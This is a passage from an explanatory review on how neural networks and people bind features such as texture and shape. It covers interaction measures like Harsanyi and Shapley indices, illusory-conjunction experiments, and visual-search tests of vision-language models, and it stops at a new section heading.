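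Each input had an average of 10.2 to 79.1 large interactions, depending on the network, out of about 2,048 possible ones for images and sentences and 1,024 for motorbikes. Zhang and colleagues then used only the 100 largest to predict the score of every masked version. The predictions explained 99.7 per cent of the variation in the scores. Their theoretical argument now requires the average score to rise smoothly as more of the input becomes visible.

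Reproducing 1,024 scores with 100 weights is real compression, but it is less clear how much of that compression reflects joint processing, because the 100 weights include the effects of single regions, which a purely additive network would also have. The relevant comparison is with a model that has only ten single-region weights. Zhang and colleagues also divided each image into 25 blocks, used the ten with the strongest activity in an early layer as the regions, and left the other 15 visible throughout. If a chosen block had an effect only in combination with one of those 15, the method would record it as a single-region effect.

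### Interactions and generalisation

If interactions describe what a network has learned, those that reflect real regularities should also appear in a network trained on different images. Zhang and colleagues trained two copies of VGG-16 on separate halves of Tiny-ImageNet and counted an interaction as generalisable if it was large and had the same sign in both. More than 70 per cent of the total effect of single regions was generalisable, compared with 32.75 per cent for sixth-order interactions.

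Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, tracked how interactions changed during training. They trained VGG-11, VGG-16 and AlexNet on three image collections and BERT-Medium, a small language model, on film reviews. For each image, they used ten random patches as the regions. While the networks did about equally well on training and test data, interactions became strongest at low orders and weaker at higher ones. Once the networks began to overfit, doing worse on new data than on training data, the additional interactions were mostly of middle order. Adding random noise to the weights of trained networks also produced additional interactions of mostly middle order.

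The pattern for noise is what the number of possible interactions at each order would predict. Ten patches form 10 single-patch sets, 45 pairs and 252 sets of five, so random effects of equal size have the largest total at order five. Noise also builds up within each interaction. A sixth-order interaction combines 64 scores, so independent errors in the scores produce an error eight times as large as in one score. Two networks could therefore have different high-order interactions even if their scores for every masked image were nearly the same. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their result describes a general trend and can't identify which particular interactions will generalise.

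He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, introduced the test of transfer to a second network and found that interactions learned later were more complex and generalised less well. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?*, removed increasing shares of the weights from ResNet-56 and VGG-19. Accuracy stayed stable while mainly high-order interactions disappeared, then dropped when low-order ones disappeared too. They count orders one to three as low, so the drop could come from losing order-one effects, which involve a single region and are not interactions between regions.

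### Averaging over contexts

The Harsanyi interaction of a pair compares four pictures in which every other region is hidden. A pair may behave differently when more of the picture is visible. The Shapley interaction index therefore computes the same contrast in every context, meaning every set T of the other regions, and averages the results:

δ(T) = v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T)

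The average gives equal weight to each context size, from no other regions visible to all of them visible. For the edges of the ball, δ is 2 when the middle is hidden and 7 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 4 when it is visible, so the index is (2 + 4) / 2 = 3.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, proposed a different average that gives more weight to small contexts. Its values for single regions and pairs add up to the difference between the full score and the fully masked one. The three measures give these results for the ball:

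| Regions | Harsanyi | Shapley interaction index | Shapley-Taylor index |
|---|---|---|---|
| L and R | 2 | 3 | 2.67 |
| L and M | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| M and R | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| L, M and R | 2 | not computed | not computed |

Combinations of regions account for 4 points of the ball's score. The Harsanyi and Shapley-Taylor columns add up to 4, while the Shapley interaction index adds up to 5 because it counts part of the three-way interaction more than once. Both Shapley indices also make the left edge and the middle appear to interact as a pair, although they interact only when the right edge is visible.

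Averaging can also hide interactions. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider a majority rule, which gives 1 if at least two of three features are present and 0 otherwise. For any pair, δ is 1 when the third feature is absent and −1 when it is present. The Shapley interaction index averages these values to 0 for every pair, so a researcher who reported only that index would conclude that no two features interact. The Harsanyi interactions, however, are 1 for each pair and −2 for all three features.

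*Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) computes interactions for every component of a network's output and combines them into one overall size. This size has no sign, so it can't distinguish features that reinforce each other from features that are redundant.

### Second derivatives

Another approach is to make tiny changes to the input instead of hiding parts of it. The second derivative of the score with respect to two inputs measures how much a small change in one alters the effect of a small change in the other. For the score ax + by + cxy, this derivative is c.

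Many networks use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative inputs with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Their output consists of linear pieces joined at sharp bends, so the second derivative is zero everywhere except at the bends, where it does not exist. For example, a ReLU unit that receives x + y − 1 outputs 1 when both features are present and 0 in the other three cells. The interaction contrast is 1, but the second derivative at the picture with both features is 0.

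Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) introduced Integrated Hessians in *Explaining Explanations*. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. The method therefore replaces each ReLU with a smooth curve of nearly the same shape. It then combines second derivatives along the straight line from a baseline, such as a blank input, to the actual input, instead of relying on a single point. In a network that responds to either of two features but not to both, it detected the negative interaction even though second derivatives at the input itself were zero.

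Integrated Hessians and the interaction contrast differ in scale even for a simple product, cxy. With both features at 1 and a baseline of 0, Integrated Hessians divides c equally among four terms: x with y, y with x, and each feature with itself. The pair therefore receives c/2 in total, while the interaction contrast gives it c.

| Measure | Where it compares the features | Cost with n regions |
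|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi interaction of k regions | everything else hidden | 2^k scores |
| Shapley interaction index of a pair | every combination of the others | 2^n scores, or a sample |
| Second derivative | the actual image | derivatives at one point |
| Integrated Hessians | points between a baseline and the image | derivatives at many points |

A complete analysis requires 1,024 scores for ten regions and more than 33 million for 25. Sampling contexts reduces the number of scores, but Janizek and colleagues estimated that a sampled Shapley index would still take 1,000 hours for 1,000 inputs with 500 features each. Their method uses second derivatives, many of which a graphics processor can calculate in parallel, so it is faster than sampling when there are many features but slower when there are few.

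### What counts as absent

In Harsanyi's bargaining problem, a player is either in the group or not. A region of an image can't be absent in this way, because the network always receives some value for every pixel. The experimenter has to choose a baseline, meaning the values that replace a hidden region, and the choice can change the result.

*Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses the function w(p − 2)(q − 3) as an example, with p = 3 and q = 4. If the baselines are 2 for p and 3 for q, the only non-zero term is the interaction between p and q, which equals w. If both baselines are 1, there are four terms: 2w for the fully masked input, −4w for p, −3w for q and 6w for the interaction. The terms still add up to w, but the interaction is six times as large. Changing the baseline for p to 4 would reverse the interaction's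 sign.

A trained network's scores can also depend on the values that replace hidden features. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) tests a molecule classifier by hiding atoms in graphs of up to 20 atoms. The classifier's scores for the masked graphs had a standard deviation of about 0.2 when hidden atoms took the molecule's average values, and about 6.5 when all their values were set to 1.

Hiding part of an image can also add features, such as edges. Greying out two adjacent squares together leaves no edge along their shared border, so it creates fewer new edges in total than greying out each one separately. A network that only counts edges would show an interaction between the two squares, whatever was in them originally.

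To compare baselines, Ren, Zhou and colleagues hid random squares in 20 handwritten digits from MNIST and 20 small photographs from CIFAR-10. They added up the sizes of the interactions in each masked image, subtracted the amount found in pure noise, and divided by the total for the original image. A low ratio means masking removed old interactions without creating many new ones.

| Replacement for hidden squares | Digits | Photographs |
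|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Average values | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blurred image | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Values predicted from the visible squares | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned baseline | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Their remedy is the learned baseline in the last row. They adjust the replacement values until low-order interactions are as weak as possible. They argue that a masked image can look odd to people as long as masking removes the network's interactions. On artificial functions whose correct baseline they knew, the method recovered it in about 98 per cent of cases. For real networks, they assume that the simplest description is the true one. Finding few interactions with a baseline chosen to reduce them is also poor evidence that the network has few.

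Zhang and colleagues hide regions in an early layer of the network instead of in the image. This avoids painting grey squares but can still produce activity that no photograph would cause. Filling a hidden region with a plausible continuation of the picture looks more natural, but it may restore the stripes that the experimenter wanted to remove.

Small changes to the input can also change interactions greatly. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) made trivial changes to the wording around multiple-choice questions, such as writing "ANSWERS" for "Answers". Even when a language model gave the same answer, 60 to 80 per cent of its large interactions reversed their sign, more than doubled or shrank by more than half. Qin and colleagues attribute this to hidden instability in the models. Some of the change may come from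 the measure, since the interactions that changed most were high-order ones, which amplify small differences in the scores.

### From regions to features

Interactions between regions don't show whether a network processes texture and outline jointly. A network such as a BagNet can combine the two within each region and then add up the results, so the regions don't interact. Another network might detect only stripes and stop responding to more of them once it has found enough. Its regions would then interact strongly even though the outline has no effect on its output.

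Results are easier to interpret when the features are named parts rather than arbitrary squares. Ren, Gao and colleagues report that in PointNet++, a network for three-dimensional shapes, a motorbike's light and front wheel usually raised the score as a pair. But hiding a wheel removes its shape, size and position at once.

An experimenter can measure an interaction between texture and outline by generating plain and striped boxes and balls with the same position, lighting and background. In the formula, v(T) is now the score when the features in T are switched on. Three features need eight images, and four need sixteen. No part of the image is hidden, so there are no grey squares or artificial borders. Repeating the set with other positions and backgrounds shows whether the interaction is consistent or whether positive and negative values cancel in the average.

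This avoids only part of the baseline problem, because the experimenter still has to decide what "no stripes" means. Consider these invented scores:

| Pattern | Box | Ball |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Stripes | 1 | 5 |
| Dots | −1 | 3 |

The interaction between stripes and roundness is 5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 3 when the baseline is a plain surface, and 5 − 3 − 1 + (−1) = 0 when the baseline is dots. Both results are correct, because the ball's outline strengthens the effect of any pattern, but no more for stripes than for dots.

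Generated images can also fail to separate the features completely. Changing an object's outline from a box to a ball changes the local texture too, because stripes stay straight on the side of a box but curve with the surface of a ball. Flat images with identical stripes inside different outlines would avoid this but look less like photographs.

### The same interaction from different mechanisms

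A non-zero interaction shows that, for the chosen images, baseline and scale, the score is not a sum of separate effects of the features. The result can differ even between two scales as similar as a class's logit and its log odds. Zhang's group measures the log odds of the right class, log(p/(1 − p)), which compares it with all the other classes combined. Suppose the only classes are "ball", "cushion" and "lamp", and all three logits are 0 until one region raises the logit of "cushion" by 5 and another raises that of "lamp" by 5. Every logit is additive, but the log odds of "ball" have an interaction of about 3.6. Even a BagNet could therefore show interactions between distant patches on the log-odds scale.

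Suppose the logit is 0 with neither feature, 1 with stripes alone, 1 with a round outline alone and 4 with both, which gives an interaction of 2. One network might produce these values by adding the evidence for each feature, plus a bonus of 2 from a unit that responds only when both are present. Another might add the evidence and square the total, which also gives (1 + 1)² = 4 with both features. Testing with stronger stripes can distinguish the two networks. With twice the stripe evidence and no outline, the first gives 2 and the second gives 4.

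No test of the output can distinguish the second network from a third that computes x², y² and 2xy in separate units and adds the results. Both networks give the same score for every image because (x + y)² = x² + y² + 2xy, but only the third has a unit that multiplies stripes by roundness.

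## Visual search and illusory conjunctions in people and models

Psychologists use visual search to study how people bind features to objects. Participants look for a target among other items, called distractors, and the experimenter varies the number of items in the display, called the set size.

Suppose the target is a striped ball. If all the distractors are plain balls, stripes anywhere in the image show that the target is present. If the distractors are striped boxes and plain balls, every display contains both stripes and round outlines, whether or not the target is there. Detecting those features then doesn't reveal whether the target is present, so the searcher must check whether a single object has both.

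### Feature integration theory

Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, proposed that people process such displays in two stages. First, the visual system automatically registers simple features such as colour and orientation across the whole visual field, with a separate map for each dimension. Then people attend to one location at a time, and the features at that location combine into an object. Without attention, the visual system registers that something is red and something is vertical, but not reliably whether the same object is both.

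The theory predicts that the number of distractors hardly affects the search for a target with a unique feature. To find a conjunction target, people have to attend to the items one at a time. If checking an item takes t milliseconds, they need nt milliseconds to establish that a display of n items has no target. When the target is present, they find it about halfway through on average, after (n + 1)t/2 milliseconds. Each extra item should therefore add t milliseconds when the target is absent and t/2 when it is present.

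Treisman and Gelade showed six people displays of 1, 5, 15 or 30 coloured letters. The distractors were always brown Ts and green Xs. In one condition the target was a green T, and in the other it was either a blue letter or an S, which people could identify by a single feature. People pressed one key if they saw a target and another if not. The last two columns give the response times predicted by the straight lines Treisman and Gelade fitted to the results.

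| Target | Slope, present | Slope, absent | 30 items, present | 30 items, absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green T | 28.7 ms per item | 67.1 ms per item | 1,259 ms | 2,410 ms |
| Blue letter or S | 3.1 ms per item | 25.1 ms per item | 541 ms | 1,267 ms |

The slope for the green T was a little less than half as steep when the target was present as when it was absent, close to the prediction. With only one item on display, people recognised the green T as fast as the other targets, so the conjunction was difficult only when other items were present. The slope of 25.1 when feature targets were absent does not fit a purely parallel search. Treisman and Gelade suggest that people who notice no target tend to look through the display before they answer "no".

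Another explanation is that the green T is hard to find because it resembles both kinds of distractor, whereas a blue T resembles only one. To test this, Treisman and Gelade had people search for a medium-sized ellipse among smaller and larger ones. This search was even slower, sometimes taking about three seconds, but as the set size grew, the times levelled off instead of rising in a straight line. They concluded that a search can be difficult even when people don't check the items one by one.

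They also varied how easy the colours and shapes were to tell apart. Each extra item added 20.5 milliseconds to the search for a red O among green Os and red Ns, but 55.1 milliseconds to the search for a green T among green Xs and blue Ts, where the green and blue were very similar. The slopes were again roughly twice as steep when the target was absent. Both targets are conjunctions of a colour and a letter, so the slope depends heavily on how similar the features are.

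If people could develop a detector for green Ts, practice should flatten the slope of search time against the number of items. Two people completed 13 blocks of the conjunction search, 1,664 trials in all. They became faster over about the first seven blocks, but at the end their search times still rose linearly with the number of items. This is some evidence against a learned conjunction detector, but it comes from only two people and one pair of features.

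### Illusory conjunctions

If attention joins features, people who cannot attend to each object should sometimes combine features from different objects. A person who briefly sees a red X and a green N might report a red N. Treisman and Schmidt (1982), in *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects*, called such reports illusory conjunctions and expected them when the display is brief or another task takes up attention.

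*Principles of feature integration in visual perception* (Prinzmetal, 1981) describes one of their experiments, in which people briefly saw three coloured letters between two black digits. They had to report the digits first, then whether a target such as a red N had been present.

| Example display | Type | "Yes" responses |
|---|---|---|
| Red N, green X, blue S | target present | 68% |
| Green N, red X, blue S | both target features, in different letters | 35% |
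| Green N, brown X, blue S | one target feature | 22% |

The first two displays contain the same colours and letters. If people had registered only a list of features, they would have said "yes" equally often to both, so the difference between 68 and 35 per cent shows that they often bound the features correctly. The difference between 35 and 22 per cent is the evidence for illusory conjunctions.

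That evidence has two weaknesses. First, additive pooling would also produce more "yes" responses when both target features are present, even if nobody ever saw a red N. Second, misperceiving a single feature could cause a false alarm in two ways in the second display, since the green N could look red or the red X could look like an N. Only the first mistake is possible in the third display. If both mistakes were equally common and accounted for all the false alarms, the false alarm rate for the second display would be 1 − 0.78 × 0.78, or about 39 per cent, without any exchange of features. Mistakes about letters may be much rarer than mistakes about colours, but the experiment as described does not show whether they are.

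Prinzmetal's own experiment deals better with both objections. Twelve people looked for a plus sign in two rows of circles that appeared for about 80 milliseconds. Some displays had no plus sign but contained a vertical line in one circle and a horizontal line in another. People reported a plus sign in 22 per cent of these displays when the two lines were in the same row and in 15 per cent when they were in different rows, although the distance between the lines was the same. When both lines had the same orientation, and so could not form a plus sign, they reported one in 7 and 5 per cent of displays respectively. If people had only pooled evidence for the two lines, the row should not have mattered, so the result suggests that they did combine lines, especially within a perceptual group. Five of the twelve said, without being asked, that they had seen extra plus signs or lines.

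It is less certain that a lack of attention causes these errors. Treisman and Schmidt found that illusory conjunctions disappeared when people no longer had to report the digits. But dropping the digit task also changed how long the letters were visible, how soon people could report them and whether they knew where to look. Navon and Ehrlich (1995), in *Illusory conjunctions*, removed these differences. People reported features from the wrong object more often than features that were not in the display, and by the same amount with and without the digit task.

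In *Intrusions into the shadow of attention*, Henderson and McClelland (2020) argue that most published illusory conjunctions come from crowding, in which nearby items interfere with each other in peripheral vision. Crowding occurs even when people have plenty of time and no second task. To study the remaining cases, they placed a coloured target letter and a distractor letter on opposite sides of where people were looking, too far apart to crowd each other.

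They also corrected for guessing. The letters in each display used two of four possible colours, so someone who guesses should name the distractor's colour on a quarter of trials and an absent colour on half. If 12 per cent of reports name an absent colour, guessing also accounts for 6 per cent that name the distractor's colour, and only distractor-colour reports above that 6 per cent count as illusory conjunctions.

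Feature integration theory suggests that illusory conjunctions occur only when the target and distractor letters both lie within the region people attend to. Henderson and McClelland found instead that these errors were common when the target letter was slightly closer than a digit to the centre of gaze, while the distractor's position made little difference. They propose that attending to a digit weakens the processing of letters between it and the centre of gaze, which allows colours from elsewhere to be combined with those letters. In one experiment, people learned only after the display whether to report the letter or the digits first. Reporting the letter first reduced the errors but did not eliminate them, so forgetting while reporting the digits cannot fully explain them.

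*Demystifying visual awareness* (2020) instead attributes the errors in central vision to the complexity of identifying digits and letters at the same time. The effect itself seems robust, since *The eye that binds* (2019) found it in three different tests and in most participants, though participants differed widely.

### Fast searches for conjunctions

During the 1980s, researchers found many conjunction searches in which set size had little or no effect. In *Conjunction Search Revisited*, Treisman and Sato (1990) list several, including searches for combinations of shape with direction of movement and of colour with depth. Most of these experiments used features that were very easy to tell apart, such as bright red and green.

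Conjunction detectors would be one explanation, but giving every combination its own detector takes a very large number of them. With 100 distinguishable values on each of four dimensions, a system would need 100 million conjunction detectors, compared with 400 feature detectors. Treisman and Sato therefore considered detectors for only a few pairs of dimensions, such as the pairs that single neurons in early visual areas are known to respond to jointly. However, search speeds for different pairs of dimensions seemed unrelated to which pairs these neurons respond to.

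Search speed correlated closely with how easily people could see one set of distractors as a group separate from the rest. Each dimension also contributed additively to search speed, as if people checked each one independently. Treisman and Sato concluded that people can suppress all locations with an unwanted feature. To find a red vertical bar among green vertical and red horizontal bars, they could suppress everything green and everything horizontal, leaving only the target. This revised the original theory, in which attention could only move from place to place.

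Jeremy Wolfe, Kyle Cave and Susan Franzel had proposed a similar explanation, called Guided Search, in 1989. In their model, the separate feature maps feed a priority map. An item gets high priority if it stands out from its neighbours or has features of the target. Attention visits items in order of priority, and people identify them one at a time, as in the original theory.

A simple model shows how separate detectors can produce a fast conjunction search. If each item gets one point for being red and one for being vertical, a red vertical target scores 2 and every distractor, which has only one of those features, scores 1. With random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 added to each score, any given distractor outranks the target about 8 per cent of the time, so an average of 2.4 out of 31 distractors will outrank it. If attention visits items in order of score and checking an item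 takes 50 milliseconds, each extra distractor adds about 4 milliseconds to the search, compared with 25 if attention visited items at random. The priority map only adds the feature scores at each location, and nothing registers the conjunction until attention arrives.

Search efficiency is a matter of degree because attention can be guided. Wolfe (2020) gives typical slopes of about 1 millisecond per item for a target with a unique feature, 20 for a T, and 7 for a T whose colour is known. A conjunction can be easier to find than one of its features. In *Categorical grouping is not required for guided conjunction search*, each extra item added 6 to 7 milliseconds when people searched for a combination of colour and orientation, but 21 when they searched by orientation alone. A steep slope is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that a task requires binding.

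A steep slope doesn't prove that people check items one at a time, because processing all the items at once can produce the same slope. Suppose people process the items together with a fixed total capacity, completing one every 60 milliseconds on average. Each completed item frees capacity for the others, so the pace stays the same. For some random distributions of completion times, ruling out 30 distractors takes 1,800 milliseconds on average, and finding a target among 29 distractors takes 930. Checking items one at a time, at 60 milliseconds each, gives the same averages, so both kinds of search take about twice as long when the target is absent.

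Some searches may combine parallel and serial processing. Pashler (1987) found that in displays of fewer than eight items, search time rose equally steeply with the number of items whether or not the target was present. He suggested that people process groups of up to about eight items in parallel and move from group to group. Treisman and Sato note that other experiments show little sign of a change at eight items.

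### Search displays for vision-language models

Researchers have also given search displays to vision-language models, usually measuring accuracy instead of response time. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models Through the Lens of the Binding Problem* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 on displays with 4 to 50 distractors. The models had to detect a green circle among red ones in the feature search, and a green L among red Ls and green Ts in the conjunction search.

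All four models were perfect on the feature search at every set size. On the conjunction search, they were right about 90 per cent of the time with five objects, and accuracy dropped substantially as more were added. The pattern was the same in three-dimensional scenes with spheres and cubes. Campbell and colleagues compare these results with those of people who have to answer quickly, although they prompted the models to describe each shape before answering, which is quite unlike a brief glance.

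Their comparison also changes more than the need for binding, because the feature displays had one kind of distractor and the conjunction displays had two. Treisman and Gelade used the same distractors for both. A second experiment therefore varied the risk of binding errors more directly. The models had to list the colour and shape of every object in scenes of 10 to 15 flat shapes or 8 to 12 solid ones.

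Campbell and colleagues measured the risk by counting feature triplets. A triplet is a set of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different feature. For example:

- a green X
- a green triangle
- a yellow triangle

A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet in which the first two share a colour and the last two share a shape. If the X and the yellow triangle swap colours, the scene seems to contain a yellow X and two green triangles. The colours and shapes are the same, but the yellow X is an illusory conjunction. The number of triplets grows quickly when features repeat. For example, a green triangle in a scene with two other green objects and three other triangles, none of them green, is the middle member of 2 × 3 = 6 triplets.

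The models made the most errors in the scenes with the most triplets, and the number of objects alone did not explain this. That fits interference between objects with shared features, but illusory conjunctions don't require a triplet, since a green X and a yellow triangle can exchange colours without a third object. Scenes with many triplets also have fewer different colours and shapes, which could make it harder to keep track of the objects. The error measure counted all differences between the model's list and the correct one, including missing objects, not just exchanged features.

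In another task, Campbell and colleagues showed GPT-4v three pairs of objects, either in one image or in three separate images. Its accuracy at reporting all the features rose from 85 per cent with one image to 100 per cent with separate images. We would expect this if the objects interfered with each other, although separate images may also represent each object in more detail.

Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025), in *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, compared three models with 90 people, who saw each display only briefly. Every display contained a target, and the task was to name the quarter of the image it was in, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. In one experiment, the target was a circle larger than the others. When it was much larger, GPT-4o found it 83 per cent of the time, regardless of how many distractors there were. When it was only slightly larger, GPT-4o's accuracy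 averaged 43 per cent and fell as distractors were added. People showed a similar pattern.

This decline occurred even though size alone identified the target. Performance can therefore fall as the number of items grows, even when the task requires no conjunction, if the target is hard to distinguish from the distractors.

In another experiment, the target was a 2 among 5s or a 5 among 2s, with up to 99 distractors. When the target had a unique colour, GPT-4o was right 85 per cent of the time, regardless of the number of distractors. Its accuracy fell as distractors were added when all the digits had the same colour, and also when only the combination of colour and digit identified the target. For targets with a unique colour, Claude Sonnet 3.5 averaged 68 per cent, with a slight decline as distractors were added, and Llama 3.2 90B averaged 55 per cent. Neither showed the clear "pop-out"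 of unique features that GPT-4o did.

Burden and colleagues also trained GPT-4o further on same-coloured digits. Training on 100 or 1,000 examples improved its accuracy considerably, even with more distractors than in the training images, but accuracy still depended on set size. This resembles Treisman and Gelade's practice result, though they measured search times rather than accuracy.

Accuracy that stays constant as set size grows is not enough to show pop-out either. In a third experiment, the target was a shaded sphere lit from the opposite direction to the others. GPT-4o's accuracy hardly depended on set size but averaged only 52 per cent. Like people, it did better with spheres lit from below (73 per cent) than from above (55 per cent).

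### A larger comparison with people

In *Human-Like Attention?*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026) gave the same images to 1,250 people and three lightweight Google models: Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with its reasoning turned off, and Gemma 3 27B. The target was a plain yellow square, or a cube in three-dimensional scenes, and displays had 4 to 256 items. They used nine sets of distractors to separate the need to bind features from the variety of the distractors. Five of these sets show how the models' errors varied.

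| Distractors | What identifies the target | Models' errors |
|---|---|---|
| Blue squares and blue circles | colour | under 5% at every set size |
| Yellow circles and blue circles | shape | few, with a moderate rise in larger 3D displays |
| Textured yellow squares | material | about half of the targets missed at 256 items |
| Yellow circles and blue squares | colour and shape | over half of the absent trials wrong at 256 items |
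| Yellow circles, blue squares and blue circles | colour and shape | 40–50% overall in large displays |

The first, second and fourth rows all have two kinds of distractor. The models did much worse when they needed both colour and shape, so the variety of distractors cannot explain the whole difference. The third row shows a large drop in performance for a single feature that is hard to see.

Across the nine conditions, each tested in two and three dimensions, the models' error rates had a rank correlation of 0.82 with people's error rates and 0.91 with their response times. However, these correlations are based on 18 averages, covering searches from very easy to very hard. Two different systems could have similar difficulty rankings because some displays contain less useful information than others. Zhang and colleagues likewise attribute the agreement to the objective difficulty of the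 displays and conclude that the underlying computations differ.

The last row of the table supports their view. People found this search easier than the one in the row above, although it had more kinds of distractor. In a display of 128 items with a target, 65 were yellow in the simpler version and only 43 in the more varied one. Someone who ignores everything blue therefore has fewer items to check in the more varied version. The models did worse on that version, so they do not seem to have restricted the search this way.

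People and models also differed when the target was absent. People took longer on absent trials than on present ones in all but the easiest searches, and they made fewer errors. In difficult displays, the models tended to give one answer more than the other. With yellow circles and blue squares, they missed at most 9 per cent of the targets but often reported a target that was not there. When they had to combine colour, shape and material in three-dimensional scenes, they missed up to 79 per cent of the targets but were almost always right when the target was absent.

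### Reasoning tokens as search effort

Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, used the number of reasoning tokens, the pieces of text that some models produce before answering, as a substitute for response time. The feature target was a red T among black Ts, and the conjunction target was a red T among red Ls and black Ts. Displays had 4, 8, 16 or 32 items, with 25 trials for each combination of target type, set size and target presence or absence.

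Every model was perfect on the feature search. On the conjunction search with 32 items, GPT-4o was right 50 per cent of the time and o4-mini 54 per cent, almost entirely because they missed targets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 90 per cent without extended reasoning and 98 per cent with it. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the two most advanced models in the June 2026 study, also reached 98 per cent. A score of 98 per cent is 49 correct answers out of 50, counting trials with and without a target, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 90 to nearly 100 per cent.

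GPT-5.5 used about the same number of tokens for feature searches at every set size. For conjunction searches, it used about 5 more tokens per extra item when the target was present. Wick compared the slopes with those from an earlier experiment on people.

| Searcher and task | Target present | Target absent |
|---|---|---|
| People, conjunction | 9.2 ms per item | 25.7 ms per item |
| GPT-5.5, conjunction | 4.98 tokens per item | 2.94 tokens per item |
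| Claude Opus 4.8, conjunction | 0.90 tokens per item | 0.07 tokens per item |
| GPT-5.5, black T among black Ls | 3.8 tokens per item | 12.5 tokens per item |

In the conjunction search, both models had steeper slopes when the target was present, whereas people have steeper slopes when it is absent. Wick suggests that the models may use tokens to locate and confirm a target they have found, and stop early when they answer "no". But GPT-5.5 showed the human pattern when it looked for a black T among black Ls, so the reversal is not a general property of how this model searches. It may depend on whether colour can narrow the search.

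Claude Opus 4.8 adjusts its own amount of reasoning and used a median of about five tokens per trial on the red T task. On trials with black Ts and Ls, it always answered correctly after three or four tokens, whatever the set size. Token counts do not measure computation done before the first token, so the nearly flat slopes do not show that the model's internal processing was effortless.

Wick also tested whether the extra tokens came from the difficulty of reading small letters. Blurring the crowded displays did not reduce either model's accuracy. GPT-5.5 used no more tokens on slightly blurred displays than on the original sharp ones, and only severe blurring increased the number. Poor resolution therefore does not seem to be the main reason for GPT-5.5's slope. The model may still have written more about busier images without checking each item. Finding out would require its reasoning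 text.

People easily find a tilted bar among vertical ones, so they should also easily tell when there is none. In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 was right on only 51 of 100 displays in which all the bars were vertical, because it often reported a tilted one. GPT-5.5 made no errors but used a median of 241 tokens, compared with 69 in the reverse task of searching for a vertical bar among tilted ones. The wording may have contributed to the difference, since one question asked about a "tilted" bar and the other about a "vertical" bar.

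The study's 25 trials per cell are enough to detect large effects like GPT-5.5's slope, but not small differences between models. The results may not apply to later models.

### What can cause a set-size cost

The Google models in the study by Zhang and colleagues are the clearest evidence that a set-size effect does not require serial attention. Their output was a single digit, with no reasoning text in which to go through the items, yet their accuracy on conjunctions fell as items were added. Because a transformer's layers process all the patches of an image at once, something other than an item-by-item scan must have caused the errors.

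Interference between shared codes is one possible explanation for models' search errors. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) found that three open models searched less accurately when the internal codes of the target and a distractor were more similar. Adding distractors can increase the chance that at least one has a code similar to the target's.

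Image resolution is another possible explanation. A model may lose the outlines of small objects but keep their colours, which would make conjunction searches harder while leaving colour searches easy. This fits the errors with textured squares in the study by Zhang and colleagues, but it fits their two-dimensional conjunction searches less well, because the models could still find a square among circles by shape alone.

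Even with perfect resolution and no interference between objects, the task gets harder as the number of items grows. Suppose a model has a dedicated detector for red Ts at every location, and each detector has a small, independent chance of mistaking a distractor for the target. The chance of correctly answering "absent" is the chance that none of them makes this mistake:

| Chance of mistaking one distractor | 4 items | 32 items | 256 items |
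|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 96% | 72% | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | almost 100% | 99.7% | 97% |

The two rows could represent a conjunction search and a colour search, although both use the same kind of detector and neither involves attention. Raising the detectors' thresholds would reduce false alarms but increase misses. Different thresholds could therefore explain why the Google models were biased towards "present" in some difficult searches and "absent" in others.

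This calculation also limits an argument by Campbell and colleagues. They reason that a model with a separate code for every conjunction would have no interference between objects, so binding errors imply a compositional code with shared components. A conjunctive code would remove the interference that comes from shared components, but accuracy could still fall with set size if the detectors were noisy, or if the codes for a red T and a red L were similar. A drop in accuracy with set size therefore cannot alone rule out a conjunctive code.

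A result in which conjunctions are no harder to find than single features is just as ambiguous. Conjunction detectors with very little noise would produce it, but so would a priority map that adds up separate features and guides attention straight to the target.

A better test would keep the number of items constant and change only which features occur together. Suppose the target is a red N, and a model sees one of these pairs of letters:

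| Display | Features shared with the target | Can an exchange create a red N? |
|---|---|---|
| Red X, red S | colour, colour | no |
| Green N, blue N | letter, letter | no |
| Red X, green N | colour, letter | yes |
| Red S, blue N | letter, colour | yes |

The first two displays together contain the same four letters as the last two. If a model evaluates each letter independently, it should make about as many false alarms on the first two displays as on the last two. For instance, if it mistakes each of these letters for the target 10 per cent of the time, it will wrongly answer "yes" to 19 per cent of each kind of display. Clearly more false alarms on the last two displays would mean that the model exchanges features between letters or pools them across the image, and either would be a failure of binding.

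## Looking for conjunctions in internal representations

Two networks can give every image the same score even if only one of them has a unit that multiplies stripes by roundness. To tell them apart, researchers have to measure activity inside the networks. They can record single units, compare the activity patterns that different objects produce, or train a probe to read a combination of features from those patterns.

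### Single units and the problem of joins

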